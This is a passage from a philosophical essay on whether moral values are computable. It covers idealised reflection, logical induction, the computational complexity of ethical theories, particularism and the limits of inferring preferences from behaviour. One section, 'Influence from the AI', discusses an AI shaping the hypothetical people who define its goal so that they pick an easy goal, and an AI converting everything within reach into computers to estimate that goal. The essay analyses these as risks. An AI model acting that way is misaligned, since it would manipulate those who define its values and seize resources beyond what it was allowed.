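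### Whether idealised reflection ever finishes

Christiano's hypothetical person stops reflecting when they decide to. They could be satisfied with a wrong verdict, and might have changed their mind a century later. Under a stricter definition, the right verdict is the one that reflection settles on for good.

Suppose a wise person reflects on whether the nurse may disclose a diagnosis to a relative. The first verdict is "not permitted", out of respect for confidentiality. In year 3 it changes to "permitted", because the relative will have to care for the patient. In year 40, after the person has worked out how such disclosures erode trust in hospitals, it changes back to "not permitted", and it never changes again.

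A program that simulates the reflection and displays the current verdict is right from year 40 onwards, but a nurse watching the screen can't tell that the verdict is final. By year 76 the screen has read "not permitted" for 36 years, but by year 39 it had read "permitted" for just as long, and that verdict then changed. If every verdict changes only finitely often, the final verdicts are limit-computable.

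Suppose someone starts with the verdict "release the engineer", then searches the railway software for a harmful sequence of signals and changes the verdict only if they find one. The verdict changes at most once, but no program, however clever, can give the final verdict for all such software. So a limit on how often a verdict can change doesn't guarantee that a program can compute the final one.

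The final verdicts are computable outright if a program can calculate, for each question q, a year b(q) by which the verdict has changed for the last time. Let R(q, t) be the verdict on q after t years. Another program can then calculate b(q), simulate the reflection up to that year, print R(q, b(q)) and stop. The bound can be much later than the last change. If b gives a million years for the nurse's question, the program simulates 999,960 years more than it needs to, but still prints the right verdict.

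(The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose that reflection on question n begins and ends with "no", but changes to "yes" for one year if program n halts, at the moment when it halts. A program that always prints "no" gives every final verdict correctly, though nobody can compute a bound on the last change.)

For a person with a finite brain and a finite stack of notebooks in a sealed room, there is a limit on how long it takes to find out whether their verdict settles. If N bits describe the state of the whole room and no chance events intervene, the room must return to an earlier state within 2ᴺ steps and then repeat the same loop forever. A program could wait for the repetition and check whether the verdict still varies within the loop. Christiano's scheme gives the person an unlimited computer so that they can keep learning without ever returning to an earlier state, but this also removes any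 general limit on how late a change of mind can come.

Reflection might also go back and forth forever, and no program can determine in general whether it will. Someone could run any program P on inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, one at a time and in order, and reverse their verdict each time P halts. Their verdict would settle only if P ran forever on some input. Determining whether such a person ever settles is therefore as hard as determining whether a program halts on every input, which is harder than the halting problem.

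These constructions show that a defender of the view needs more than the claim that people would eventually agree with themselves. The defender also needs a reason to expect agreement by a certain time, and none of the proposals gives one. The constructions don't show that human values are uncomputable, and nobody reflects about nurses in the way they describe.

### Stopping the clock

One remedy is to stop the reflection after a fixed time and treat the verdict at that point as correct. Given enough hardware, a program can compute the verdict that 500 years of reflection would reach. In the nurse's case, that verdict would match the final one, but a ten-year limit would give the wrong verdict. For the railway software, every fixed limit gives infinitely many wrong verdicts, because the first harmful sequence can be arbitrarily long.

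*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that this replaces "what is right and wrong?", which people have thought about for thousands of years, with "how long do we run the simulation?", which hardly anyone has intuitions about. The essay allows that the simulated person's views may eventually stabilise, and then the exact time limit would matter little. But whether they do may depend on other design choices, such as whether the environment occasionally puts the person through "stress-test" events.

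Christiano faced a smaller version of this choice. A person at T might accidentally start an endless loop and hang the terminal, with catastrophic results for everyone whose future depends on U. A cut-off that stops any program after a million years would prevent many such accidents. But he ultimately wanted the person to be able to run computations of any length, which rules out any fixed cut-off, and he thought a complete safeguard would run into unresolvable problems of self-reference. A participant suggested keeping the cut-off and giving T an extra instruction that answers any halting question in one step. The definition would remain precise, but no ordinary computer could carry it out, however long it ran.

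### Different paths to different values

Long reflection may lead someone to different values depending on the order in which they meet the arguments, or on who keeps them company. Participants in the thread worried that early choices about the simulated surroundings could shape all the later ones. They also suggested that the person might go mad after ten years, give a wrong answer out of spite, or be so entertained by an infinite computer that they never start on the problem. Christiano answered that the person would probably begin by making themselves comfortable and creating a community to work with. He admitted that values might drift in other ways. For example, people who discover that they exist only in a hypothetical might well change their minds about how much people in hypotheticals matter.

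The same problem arises before the reflection starts, when someone has to decide how to model the simulated person, including whether they get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at thinking, as *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out, but the capacity to suffer may be part of what makes them care about others. This apparent engineering decision may determine the moral outcome centuries of simulated time later.

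Once all these choices are fixed, the result is definite. But the need to make them weakens the claim that the result is *the* answer to a question people were already asking. If many equally reasonable ways of reflecting lead to different sets of values, picking one set is a moral decision that the computation doesn't make.

Yudkowsky replies that the AI should act only where the paths converge and keep options open elsewhere. This is reasonable, but it may leave the AI without guidance on many contested questions. The Alignment Research Center's report gives some paths more weight than others. Suppose that breathing slightly unusual air drives people mad, but too slowly for any observer to notice. If most possible atmospheres have this effect, a procedure that relies on the typical result will treat madness as the proper outcome of reflection. The report therefore favours the conditions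 closest to those that humans are adapted to. We know from biology which air that is, but not which books, companions or order of arguments are normal for someone who is going to think for ten thousand years.

### Influence from the AI

If hypothetical people set the AI's goal, the AI has a motive to influence them. One participant in *formalizing value extrapolation* thought this might make indirect normativity unworkable. The people inside the hypothetical reason about the AI, so the AI could try to be the kind of program that leads them to choose an easy goal. It wouldn't need to send them a message, because their predictions of its behaviour would influence their choice.

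Another participant answered that the hypothetical process should begin with no input from the AI and no simulation of it. If nobody inside is thinking about the AI, it can't affect what they think. But they have to examine it eventually, or U wouldn't depend on what it does. The defence therefore works only if they first learn enough to examine the AI safely. That is demanding, though they have unlimited time to prepare, unlike real-world designers.

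Even an AI that leaves the hypothetical people alone could do harm in the real world while trying to find out what they want. If it can't predict U well by reasoning, it might convert everything within reach into computers to improve its estimate. Christiano's supporters expect it to realise that this would probably score badly under U, but it has to make that guess before it has done most of the computing.

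### Estimating a computation that nobody can run

All these proposals require the AI to hold sensible beliefs about the output of a computation it can't finish. Standard probability theory doesn't explain how to form such beliefs, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what they believe. Such a reasoner would never be unsure about a distant digit of π.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day. It treats each probability as a market price. A share in "this program outputs an even number" pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. A theorem prover gradually establishes which statements are true. Meanwhile, the algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders, each a fast program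 with its own strategy, and sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Under this condition, prices can reflect a pattern long before each case is proved. Suppose that each program in an easily generated series outputs an even number, but that proving it takes longer and longer. If the price of a share in "this program outputs an even number" kept falling below 90 cents, a trader who bought one each time would gain at least ten cents per share, and the total profit would grow without limit. The prices must therefore approach one dollar. Where no fast program can find a pattern, the prices approach the right frequencies. If no trader can beat chance at guessing the digits of π, ten cents is a sensible price for "this distant decimal of π is a 7".

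An AI could apply this to the claim that "the hypothetical person's number will be above one half". It could run the first day of the reflection, then the first week, and look for patterns that extend to runs too long for it to complete. Logical induction shows that a reasoner with limited computing power can learn about such computations in a principled way, which answers the objection that beliefs about them make no sense.

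However, its guarantees concern the long run. The price of each statement converges, but there is no computable bound on how long this takes, and on any given day a price may be badly wrong. The limiting prices are limit-computable but not computable, because a program that could calculate them to within 25 cents could separate the provable statements of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which no program can do. So an AI that estimates a final moral verdict this way has the same problem as the nurse in front of the screen. The published algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice, and it doesn't help choose which hypothetical process to estimate.

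Nobody has said what counts as a good enough approximation to idealised reflection. One reply is that no separate standard is needed, because the AI can choose the action with the highest expected U, given its uncertainty. This rule is clear, but it depends on the AI's probabilities being reasonable. Two algorithms that both satisfy Garrabrant and colleagues' condition can still disagree about U when the AI has to act.

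*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* warns that maximising a close approximation of a utility function can have very different results from maximising the function itself. Suppose an AI compares a million plans, of which one is worth 0.8 and the rest 0.5. It overrates one in a thousand of the 0.5 plans by 0.4 and estimates all the others correctly, including the best one. About a thousand plans worth 0.5 appear to be worth 0.9, so the AI chooses one of them, although 99.9% of its estimates are exactly right. In logical induction, a trader could eventually profit from such a bias by selling shares in whatever looks too good. But this works only once the true values are known, and nobody will ever finish the computation that would reveal them.

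## The view that time and memory are the real limit

Nobody could finish the centuries of idealised reflection that those proposals rely on, but much smaller moral problems can also take too long to solve. Stenseke argues that most problems that arise under the major ethical theories do. A program that solves them usually exists, so Turing's theorem is no obstacle, but the program can't finish in time to be useful.

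Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, had already compared three ways of judging actions, and found that hedonism needs less computation than consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, or deontology, which judges them by rules and duties. The last two were equally hard. Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, discussed such limits less formally. Stenseke reports that Felix Lindner and colleagues reached a different ranking in 2020. They found that checking a finished plan by deontological principles takes time proportional to the plan's length, while a utilitarian check is far harder. "Deontology" evidently covers computations of very different difficulty, and Stenseke warns against ranking whole theories by how much computation they need.

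### Choices that affect one another

Suppose a foundation can fund any of thirty aid projects in one district. If their benefits simply add up, the foundation can check each project separately and fund those that do more good than harm, which takes thirty checks.

But aid projects interact. A clinic and a road may each do a little good alone but a great deal together, because the road lets patients reach the clinic. Two clinics may compete for the same three nurses, so the second adds nothing. If any combination might have effects that its parts don't have separately, the only sure way to find the best combination is to evaluate every one. As in Stenseke's salad bar example, there are more than a billion combinations, and evaluating them at one per second would take about 34 years.

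A faster computer helps only to a limited extent. A computer that checks a billion sets of projects per second needs about one second for thirty projects, 13 days for fifty and 37 years for sixty. (Stenseke's figure for sixty, 37 billion years, is a mistake.) The order of the projects can matter too, since a road built first can carry the bricks for the clinic. Four projects allow 15 plans if order doesn't matter and 64 if it does. Ten projects allow 1,023 and 9,864,100 respectively.

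These figures cover only the comparisons. Stenseke gives his planner an imaginary oracle that returns the moral value of any plan in a single step. A real foundation would also have to predict what each plan would do.

### Outcomes, rules and character

Stenseke's survey covers consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, which centres on good character. The table shows some of the results he collects. A "PSPACE-hard" problem is at least as hard as every problem a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-hard problems would probably remain intractable even if P equalled NP.

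| Moral task | Mathematical problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions that may all interact | Best subset of n actions | Decidable, exponential time |
| Predicting an outcome | Exact probability in a causal network | Decidable, NP-hard |
| Planning with partial information | Best plan over a fixed horizon | Decidable, PSPACE-hard |
| The same, with no last step | Best plan over an infinite horizon | Undecidable |
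| Reasoning from rules | Consistency in propositional logic | Decidable, NP-hard |
| Reasoning from rules about "all" and "some" | Consistency in first-order logic | Undecidable |
| Settling on compatible behaviour | Any correlated equilibrium | Tractable |
| Settling on the best such behaviour | Nash equilibrium with the highest joint payoff | Decidable, NP-hard |
| Learning from imperfect examples | Best-fitting rule of certain simple kinds | Decidable, NP-hard |

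Most of the entries are decidable, which is the main support for the view that cost is the real limit. The undecidable ones involve an endless future or a very expressive language. (Some logics of obligation are undecidable and others aren't.)

A consequentialist has to predict outcomes, and a standard tool for this is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events whose arrows point to it. Stenseke draws one with eight yes-or-no variables for a trolley accident. A public holiday affects how many operators are on duty, which affects how stressed they are, and so on to a runaway trolley, a lever and the people on the tracks. Eight variables have only 256 combinations, but forty have more than a trillion. No known method avoids exponential growth in computation for arbitrary networks, though a chain in which each event depends only on the one before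 is easy to compute at any length.

Acting over time is harder still. Stenseke illustrates the "restless bandit" problem, in which neglected options keep changing, with a kindergarten that has more children than babysitters. A babysitter who watches one child learns what that child is doing, while the others may be getting into mischief. Finding the best way to divide the babysitters' attention is PSPACE-hard.

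Following rules seems to take less computation, but a machine that stored the right action for every situation would need a table as unmanageable as the hospital's. For the Golden Rule, Stenseke considers a version in which an agent checks each action against everyone else's preferences. With two actions and five preferences for each of eight billion people, the agent must make 80 billion checks, which a computer making a billion per second finishes in 80 seconds. But nobody knows five preferences of every living person, so this version is limited by knowledge rather than time. A version that needs less computation consults only the agent's own preferences, but it can give the wrong answer. Kant pointed out that a judge who wouldn't like to go to prison could never send anyone there.

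When other people are also choosing, the agent must anticipate their choices. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. Finding a Nash equilibrium with the highest joint payoff is NP-hard. In a correlated equilibrium, people can follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light that is red for one driver and green for another, and linear programming finds such an equilibrium in polynomial time. Even when nobody behaves strategically, agreeing on what is best for a group can be hard to compute, because identifying the winner is NP-hard under some voting rules.

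One result in Stenseke's survey shows that having less memory can improve behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If they know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can become stable if the players are machines with too little memory to count to 100.

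Stenseke doesn't try to compute virtue as a whole. He isolates one necessary part of it, the ability to learn from examples, and uses a standard result about how many examples a learner needs. Suppose there are a million candidate rules for recognising courage, one of which is correct. A learner sees n cases with correct labels and keeps any rule that fits them all. To be 99% sure that this rule is wrong in at most 5% of new cases of the same kind, it's enough that

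n ≥ (1/0.05) × ln(1,000,000/0.01) ≈ 368.4,

so 369 examples will do. For a billion candidate rules the number rises only to 507. The trouble is finding a rule that fits. Rules that combine fifty features of a situation are far too numerous to try one by one, and for several families of rules the search is NP-hard, especially if some of the labels are wrong. Stenseke adds a warning about his own results here. Large neural networks learn much better in practice than theory can yet explain.

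### If "ought" implies "can compute"

Stenseke concludes from these results that perfect moral machines are impossible, assuming that P and NP differ. His moral tractability thesis states that moral behaviour and moral thinking are limited by what agents can compute with reasonable resources. As a claim about psychology, the thesis counts against any model on which people routinely solve intractable problems. As a standard for ethics, it requires that a theory meant to guide action pose only problems its followers can solve. Stenseke presents this as a computational version of "ought implies can", the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

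If the foundation can't find the best set of sixty projects, "ought implies can" releases it from a duty to fund that set only if "can" includes being able to find out how. Suppose a nurse needs medicine from a locked cabinet and doesn't know the six-digit code. She can type any six digits, including the right ones, so in one sense she can open it. In the same sense, the foundation can fund the best set, since it only has to sign the right cheques. It would be harsh to blame the nurse for not opening the cabinet, which gives some support to the principle that "ought" implies being able to find out how, at least as a principle about blame.

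Utilitarians can instead reply that intractability is no objection to their principle, because it is a standard for judging actions and not a procedure for choosing them. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered it as such a standard. One set of projects may be the best even if nobody can identify it, just as one move may be the best in a chess position that nobody can fully analyse. But people who accept the standard still need some other procedure for deciding what to fund.

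NP-hardness can't settle whether an agent has a particular duty, because it describes how the number of steps grows across an infinite family of inputs, whereas the foundation has one list of projects and one deadline. With thirty projects, a committee that evaluates one set per second needs 34 years to check every set, and a fast computer needs a second. If "ought" implies "can compute", buying the computer may create a duty, much as a hospital that buys a scanner acquires a duty to use it. The duty depends on how many steps this agent can carry out in this case, which is compatible with Stenseke's references to an agent's resources.

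The excuse is also limited, because a foundation that can't find the best set can still see that one available proposal is better than another. If it chooses the worse one, it can't blame the difficulty of the computation.

Stenseke suggests that, for an agent with given resources, some way of deciding produces the most moral value, and that ethics could aim to recommend it. Such a procedure may well exist, but knowing that it exists doesn't make it easy to find. Stenseke himself makes the same point about equilibria. A foundation with a week to make a decision could spend the whole week looking for the best procedure and have no time left to use it.

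### Dividing a limited budget

In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) assume that a moral agent has a limited budget and study how the agent could divide it. They represent a situation as a network whose points are people or groups and whose links are influences between them. The agent chooses how many points and links to keep separate, which is its breadth, b. It also chooses its horizon, H, which they call depth.

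In the simplified model, deliberation with breadth b and horizon H requires αb + βbHᵖ units of resources, where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. With fixed resources, the longest possible horizon is roughly proportional to b^(−1/p). Doubling the breadth therefore shortens the horizon by about half if p is 1 and by about 29% if p is 2.

The worked example is a small online network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the two camps. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads and fades slowly. The scores below measure total welfare, with later steps counting for less, and a score closer to zero is better.

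| Horizon | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 steps | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector, because the benefit comes before the harm. Over ten steps, the resentment spreading through the connector's many links outweighs that benefit. In the long run, the short-sighted choice loses about 0.32 in welfare compared with the best available action, a loss Kanwal and colleagues call moral regret. Too little breadth can do the same damage. If the moderator groups the extremists with the connector, all three must get the same treatment, so the moderator cannot sanction only the extremists, however far ahead the moderator looks.

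Kanwal and colleagues use the model to reinterpret ethical theories as strategies for different circumstances. Utilitarians use their limited time and memory to consider many people. Contractualists, who hold that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, consider a few people in depth. Virtue ethicists rely on trained dispositions without looking ahead, which suits emergencies. Two people with the same values may therefore disagree because they divide their effort differently.

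Limits on time and memory probably explain some moral disagreements, but the paper's own formulas show that others would remain even with unlimited computing power. Its utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare, while its contractualist looks at whoever does worst. Suppose one policy gives nine people 10 units each and a tenth person nothing, and another gives all ten people 5 units. The utilitarian prefers the first policy, by 90 to 50, and the contractualist prefers the second, by 5 to 0.

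The cost formula also leaves out how much computation it can take, in the worst case, to search through possible actions, which is where Stenseke's exponential growth arises. With five people, there are 32 possible choices of whom to sanction, and with fifty there are more than a quadrillion. So the trade-off between breadth and depth may be much steeper than the formula implies. An agent that could calculate its regret exactly would already know the value of the best action, so regret is more useful to someone studying the agent than to the agent.

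### Good enough

Kanwal and colleagues build on the work of Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist who introduced the idea of bounded rationality in the 1950s. Simon's best-known proposal was satisficing, in which an agent sets a level that counts as good enough, examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. If none does, the agent lowers the level.

Satisficing can greatly shorten the foundation's search. If one set of projects in a hundred is good enough, and the foundation examines sets at random, it will need to look at about a hundred on average, whether there are thirty projects or sixty. A satisficer also doesn't need to know how good the best option is, whereas regret is defined by comparison with it.

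How much computation this saves, however, depends on the level required. If only one set in a billion is good enough, random search would take far too long, and deciding whether any set reaches a demanding level can itself be NP-hard. The level also has to be morally justified. Stenseke raises this problem in reply to the suggestion that morality requires only permissible actions, not the best ones. He has a point, but ordinary morality already contains many thresholds. For example, a doctor who gives competent treatment has usually done her duty even if a slightly better treatment existed.

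### Hard problems that people solve anyway

Some patients who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to donate but isn't a match. Two such pairs can swap kidneys, or three can exchange them in a ring. Finding the exchanges that give the most transplants is tractable if only two-way swaps are allowed. In 2007, David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm proved that the problem is NP-hard if rings of three are also allowed, but they also presented a program that found optimal exchanges in simulated pools of 10,000 patients.

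NP-hardness concerns the hardest inputs of each size, and the inputs people actually meet may be much easier. Stenseke acknowledges this, and also that a problem can be intractable in general but easy when some feature of the input is small. For example, if the thirty aid projects are divided equally among six regions and affect one another only within a region, the foundation can solve each region separately. The five projects in each region form 32 possible sets, counting the empty one, so the foundation needs only 192 evaluations instead of about a billion.

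Stenseke argues that real moral problems contain at least as much information as his simplified versions, so the difficulty of the simplified versions is a reasonable lower limit on the difficulty of the real ones. But extra information can make a problem easier. For example, a map showing which projects are in which region makes the short calculation possible. The version in which any combination may have any value is also unrealistic, because writing down those values would take more than a billion entries, which is more than any foundation's report contains.

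Typical cases aren't always the relevant ones, though. The engineer who writes the railway software chooses what the robot guard has to examine, and if she wants to hide something, she will choose a hard case. The same is true wherever someone gains by confusing the judge. No one has measured how hard everyday moral problems typically are, either, so the success with kidneys is encouraging only for kidney allocation and perhaps for similar allocation problems.

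Where the exact answer is out of reach, an approximation may do. Some versions of the foundation's problem have very good ones:

- If benefits add up but the projects have different costs, finding the best choice within a budget is NP-hard. A standard method gets within 1% of it in polynomial time.
- If projects do no harm and merely overlap, so that each adds less as the foundation funds more of the others, it can choose them one at a time, always taking the one that adds most. To pick ten of thirty takes 255 evaluations and guarantees at least 63% of the greatest possible benefit.

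Other problems are also hard to approximate. In arbitrary causal networks, even estimating a probability to within a useful margin is NP-hard. A fast method exists for networks without extreme conditional probabilities, but it doesn't cover events that are very unlikely given their causes, and rare disasters are often what a consequentialist most needs to estimate. Finding an equilibrium close to the highest joint payoff is also NP-hard. In the general version of the kindergarten problem, even deciding whether the best achievable reward is above zero is PSPACE-hard. A method that always came within some percentage of the best reward would answer that question, so probably no tractable method of this kind exists. Guarantees become possible if the number of babysitters on duty only has to be right on average.

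An approximation also needs a quantity to approximate. A plan that saves 99 lives when 100 were possible is nearly the best plan, and for most purposes that will be enough. But a plan that kills one innocent person to save the rest breaks an absolute ban on killing, because such a ban can't be partly obeyed. For theories built on strict prohibitions, the useful shortcut is to look for a plan that certainly breaks no rule, even if better permissible plans exist. Doing nothing often qualifies, but not if the rules also include a duty to help.

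## The view that values cannot be written down as rules

Stenseke's planner relies on an oracle for the moral value of each plan. According to the last of the four views, this reliance is already a problem, because nobody can write down the standard the oracle would apply.

### McDowell's argument

In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) argues that no reasonably adult moral outlook can be reduced to a set of principles from which a good person could deduce what to do, given the facts of the case. He follows Aristotle, who held that the best generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part. However carefully someone draws up a code, cases will arise in which applying it mechanically strikes them as wrong. They need not have changed their mind, since the code never fully captured what they thought.

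Suppose someone about to leave for a party learns that a friend is in trouble. A kind person stays to talk. Concern for friends explains this, but the same concern could lead someone to help a friend when they shouldn't, for example by lying to the police. McDowell denies that anyone can rank concerns in advance to settle which should take priority in every situation. Instead, the kind person relies on an ability to see which fact matters in each case.

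McDowell argues that judgements can be consistent without a rule behind them, using an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. The answers up to 1000 fit the teacher's rule, but they also fit others. No finite run of correct answers reveals a mechanism in the pupil's mind that guarantees the next one. McDowell thinks our confidence in people who add rests instead on shared human responses, including a shared sense of what is similar to what, and he doesn't take this as a reason to distrust them. If arithmetic depends on these responses, then depending on them openly doesn't make moral judgement any less rational.

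Children learn to be kind from a few examples and some explanation of why each was the right thing to do. McDowell admits that this is remarkable. But it would be at least as remarkable if they had to guess, from the same examples, a universal formula that none of their teachers could state.

### Reasons that change sides

Moral particularists doubt that morality depends on principles at all. Their main argument is that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and a reason against it in another, a view they call holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that a remark's being funny may be a reason to make it at dinner and a reason not to make it at a funeral. Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, recounts an example from Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist. Having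 borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it.

Holism alone doesn't rule out writing morality down as rules. "Return what you borrow unless the lender stole it" is still a rule, and a programmer could add the exception in one line. Particularists must also claim that the exceptions never run out. One version of this claim is that no finite set of principles explains all the moral truths. The philosopher Selim Berker takes particularists to be committed to a similar claim, that no finite statement can express how reasons combine into a verdict. He thinks this leaves them unable to explain what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of an action.

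### Uncodifiable and uncomputable

A judgement is uncodifiable if nobody can state it as a rule for people to apply, and uncomputable if no program can make it correctly in every case. Neither implies the other. The robot guard's rule is to detain the engineer if and only if her software could send a trolley onto a closed track. That rule fits in one sentence, but no program can apply it correctly to all software. Most people can't say how they recognise a friend's face, yet programs can recognise faces.

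Suppose the hospital's form has twenty yes-or-no questions, and the hospital trains a small neural network on experienced nurses' verdicts on 5,000 different sets of answers. If the network has one layer of ten units between the answers and the verdict, it consists of 221 numbers. It can give a verdict on any of the 1,048,576 possible sets of answers with about 210 multiplications. The nurses could not have written down those numbers, and reading them wouldn't tell anyone why a disclosure is permitted.

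The 221 numbers could themselves be called a rule, and in that sense every computable judgement is codifiable, because a program is a finite text. But a moral principle has to do more than produce verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides of the debate generally agree that a vast list of possible situations with their verdicts wouldn't count as one, partly because it would explain nothing. McDowell denies that any principle could serve as a premise in a good person's reasoning, and he could be right even if the network always agreed with the good person.

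His argument doesn't exclude such a network. Wittgenstein's point applies to adding 2 as much as to kindness, and a pocket calculator can add 2. McDowell allows that knowing about a physiological mechanism could give us good scientific grounds for not expecting someone to write 1004 after 1000. If scientists could predict a kind person's verdicts from her brain, a program might be able to as well. Particularists also expect good people to be predictable. A review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* (2004) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts an agent who is predictable because he accepts principles with one who is predictable because she reliably assesses the reasons in each case.

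The point about finite evidence does apply to the network. There are 2^1,043,576 ways to assign verdicts to all the forms while agreeing with the nurses on the 5,000 they judged, and training selects one of them. When a new nurse learns from a few dozen cases, her colleagues expect her to judge later cases as they would, because she shares their human nature and much of their upbringing. The network shares neither, so its agreement with the nurses so far is weaker evidence that it will agree with them on the next form.

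Some particularists may also be committed to uncomputability, because if nothing finite can express the function from cases to right verdicts, no program can compute it. They then face the difficulty of explaining how people reach right verdicts. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe someone who judges an action wrong on hearing that it broke a promise, right on learning that it saved a life, and wrong again on learning that it cost many more lives. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that there must be a pattern in how such verdicts depend on the facts, or nobody could learn moral words from a limited number of examples and apply them to new cases.

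Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, defends the particularist idea that right actions may share nothing that non-moral terms could capture. Even so, a program that reproduced a person's thinking would match their moral judgement, including its mistakes. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, adds that the apparent mismatch between evaluative and descriptive categories has causes that are not specific to values, so it would be odd if the mismatch were a problem for programs only in ethics.

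### One pattern of choices, three explanations

A machine might work out what people value from what they do, without being given rules. In AI research this is called inverse reinforcement learning. The machine observes behaviour and infers a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a score. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that behaviour alone can't determine these scores, because it depends on two unknowns, the reward function and the "planner". The planner is the paper's term for whatever turns a person's reward function into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes.

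Suppose a nurse always discloses a diagnosis to relatives if the patient has agreed and always keeps quiet if the patient has refused. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Patient agreed: disclose / keep quiet | Patient refused: disclose / keep quiet | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the lowest reward |
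| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Follows the pattern regardless |

All three predict the same behaviour, but what a robot assistant should do depends on which is true. If the nurse is rational, the robot should help her keep her patients' secrets. If she is anti-rational, it should reveal the secrets, because that is what she wants and reliably fails to do. If she is indifferent, nothing it does matters to her. Watching her for longer won't show which is true, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

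Any reward function fits the observed behaviour, even one that rewards only iron atoms, if the planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues then implies that the robot has no safe choice, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable total reward) at least half the worst possible regret.

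### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists tend to prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. An explanation and its opposite are almost equally simple, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner.

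The three explanations in the table are also close to the simplest possible, since each is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation that fits the nurse's behaviour. Whatever the shortest explanation is, applying its planner to its reward gives her pattern of choices, and a few more lines of code turn that pattern into any row of the table.

This doesn't yet show that Occam's razor picks the wrong explanation. The sensible explanation, which people would endorse on reflection, might be the shortest. A small difference in length could then be decisive, because the usual weighting halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, making a rival that is ten bits longer 1,024 times less probable.

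Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the rows in the table. A realistic planner must include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to distinguish mistakes from unusual tastes, though cultures disagree about which is which and individuals change their minds. These are good reasons to expect a long explanation, but the shortest program for a person's behaviour may also be very long.

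Other measures of simplicity don't clearly do better. Counting running time doesn't rule out the indifferent explanation, because copying the pattern takes hardly any longer than producing it. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out all three rows, but not necessarily a hybrid that uses one row in some situations and another in the rest.

Looking inside the agent may help us work out what it wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce him by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. If we could read the program she follows, we might see whether it calls when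 her estimated chance of winning is high or when it is low. We would still need to know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled at all.

This argument applies to computing values as well as codifying them. Every explanation in the table is trivial to compute, and a large neural network that learns only from behaviour has no way to choose between them either. To choose, a machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Definitions of value by idealised reflection assume that what people would conclude after long thought reveals what they value. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about who is behaving foolishly. A designer could try to build some of them into a machine, but observation alone won't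 show which are correct.

### Preferences and values

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. If the nurse blurts out a diagnosis at the end of a double shift, the machine should treat tiredness as a likelier explanation than a wish to betray secrets. It should also give more weight to what she does after careful thought. This assumption makes the anti-rational explanation implausible, because a shortage of time doesn't explain why anyone would reliably pick the worst option.

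Even correctly inferred preferences may be a poor substitute for values. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. Suppose a patient prefers Dr Adams to Dr Brown because Dr Adams is honest. If Dr Adams starts lying, a machine that has recorded only the ranking will still book Dr Adams. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from richer concepts, such as honesty, health and beauty, which both describe and evaluate things.

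A single scale can also misrepresent how people compare options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may not prefer either country to the other. An extra £100 a year in the richer country probably wouldn't change that, though it would if the two options were exactly equal. No utility function can represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

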